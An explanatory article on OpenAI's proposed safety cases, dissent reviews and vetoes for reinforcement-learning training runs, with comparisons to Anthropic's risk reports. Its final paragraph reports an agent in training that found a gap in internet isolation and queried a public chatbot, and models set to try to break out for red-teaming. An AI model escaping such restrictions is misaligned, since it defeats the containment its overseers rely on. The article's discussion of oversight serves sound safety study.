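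On 28 September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. Ideally this documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applied the idea to training, before deployment. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

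Several parts of the proposal described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* address honest mistakes. People and AI agents would review the training data and repair faulty tasks, and graders would not see the model's reasoning. Developers would keep unalterable records of what models did. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a system-prompt edit or a fault in serving software.

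Other arrangements concern what happens after someone notices a problem. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 卜 reports that under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, whereas in most reviews a change goes ahead if nobody speaks up.

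A safety case can still contain an honest mistake. In a safety case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic would probably have written, wrongly, that it did not train on the model's chain of thought. To catch the error, the dissenting reviewer would have had to ask for evidence, such as an altered-input test, instead of checking whether the argument was consistent. The vetoes also belong to senior managers rather than the engineers who know the code. OpenAI wants performance reviews to hold a run's leaders accountable for its safety. This gives them a reason to ask hard questions, but it could also make them less eager to hear about problems if reported problems count against them.

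In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi judged that the full proposal might not be enough but would be "miles ahead of where we are today". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to the public, and that these requirements slowed its releases. The slower pace is a drawback of the reforms, and it doesn't show how many defects they prevent.

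Anthropic had already started publishing risk reports. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the company recalls that reviewers of its first report disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that errors in its processes reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic later that year also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

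There is little evidence yet on whether the reforms work. In August OpenAI said it had begun to isolate risky training work from the internet, but in September an agent in training found a gap in the restrictions and queried a public chatbot, so the isolation was either incomplete or inadequate. OpenAI has since decided to train its leading models without live internet access, and has its strongest models continually try to break out so that engineers can find remaining gaps. Counting disclosed incidents won't settle whether this helps, because better monitoring can raise the count even as the number of errors falls. A company could learn more by planting the same kinds of error before and after a reform and comparing how many its staff and software catch.
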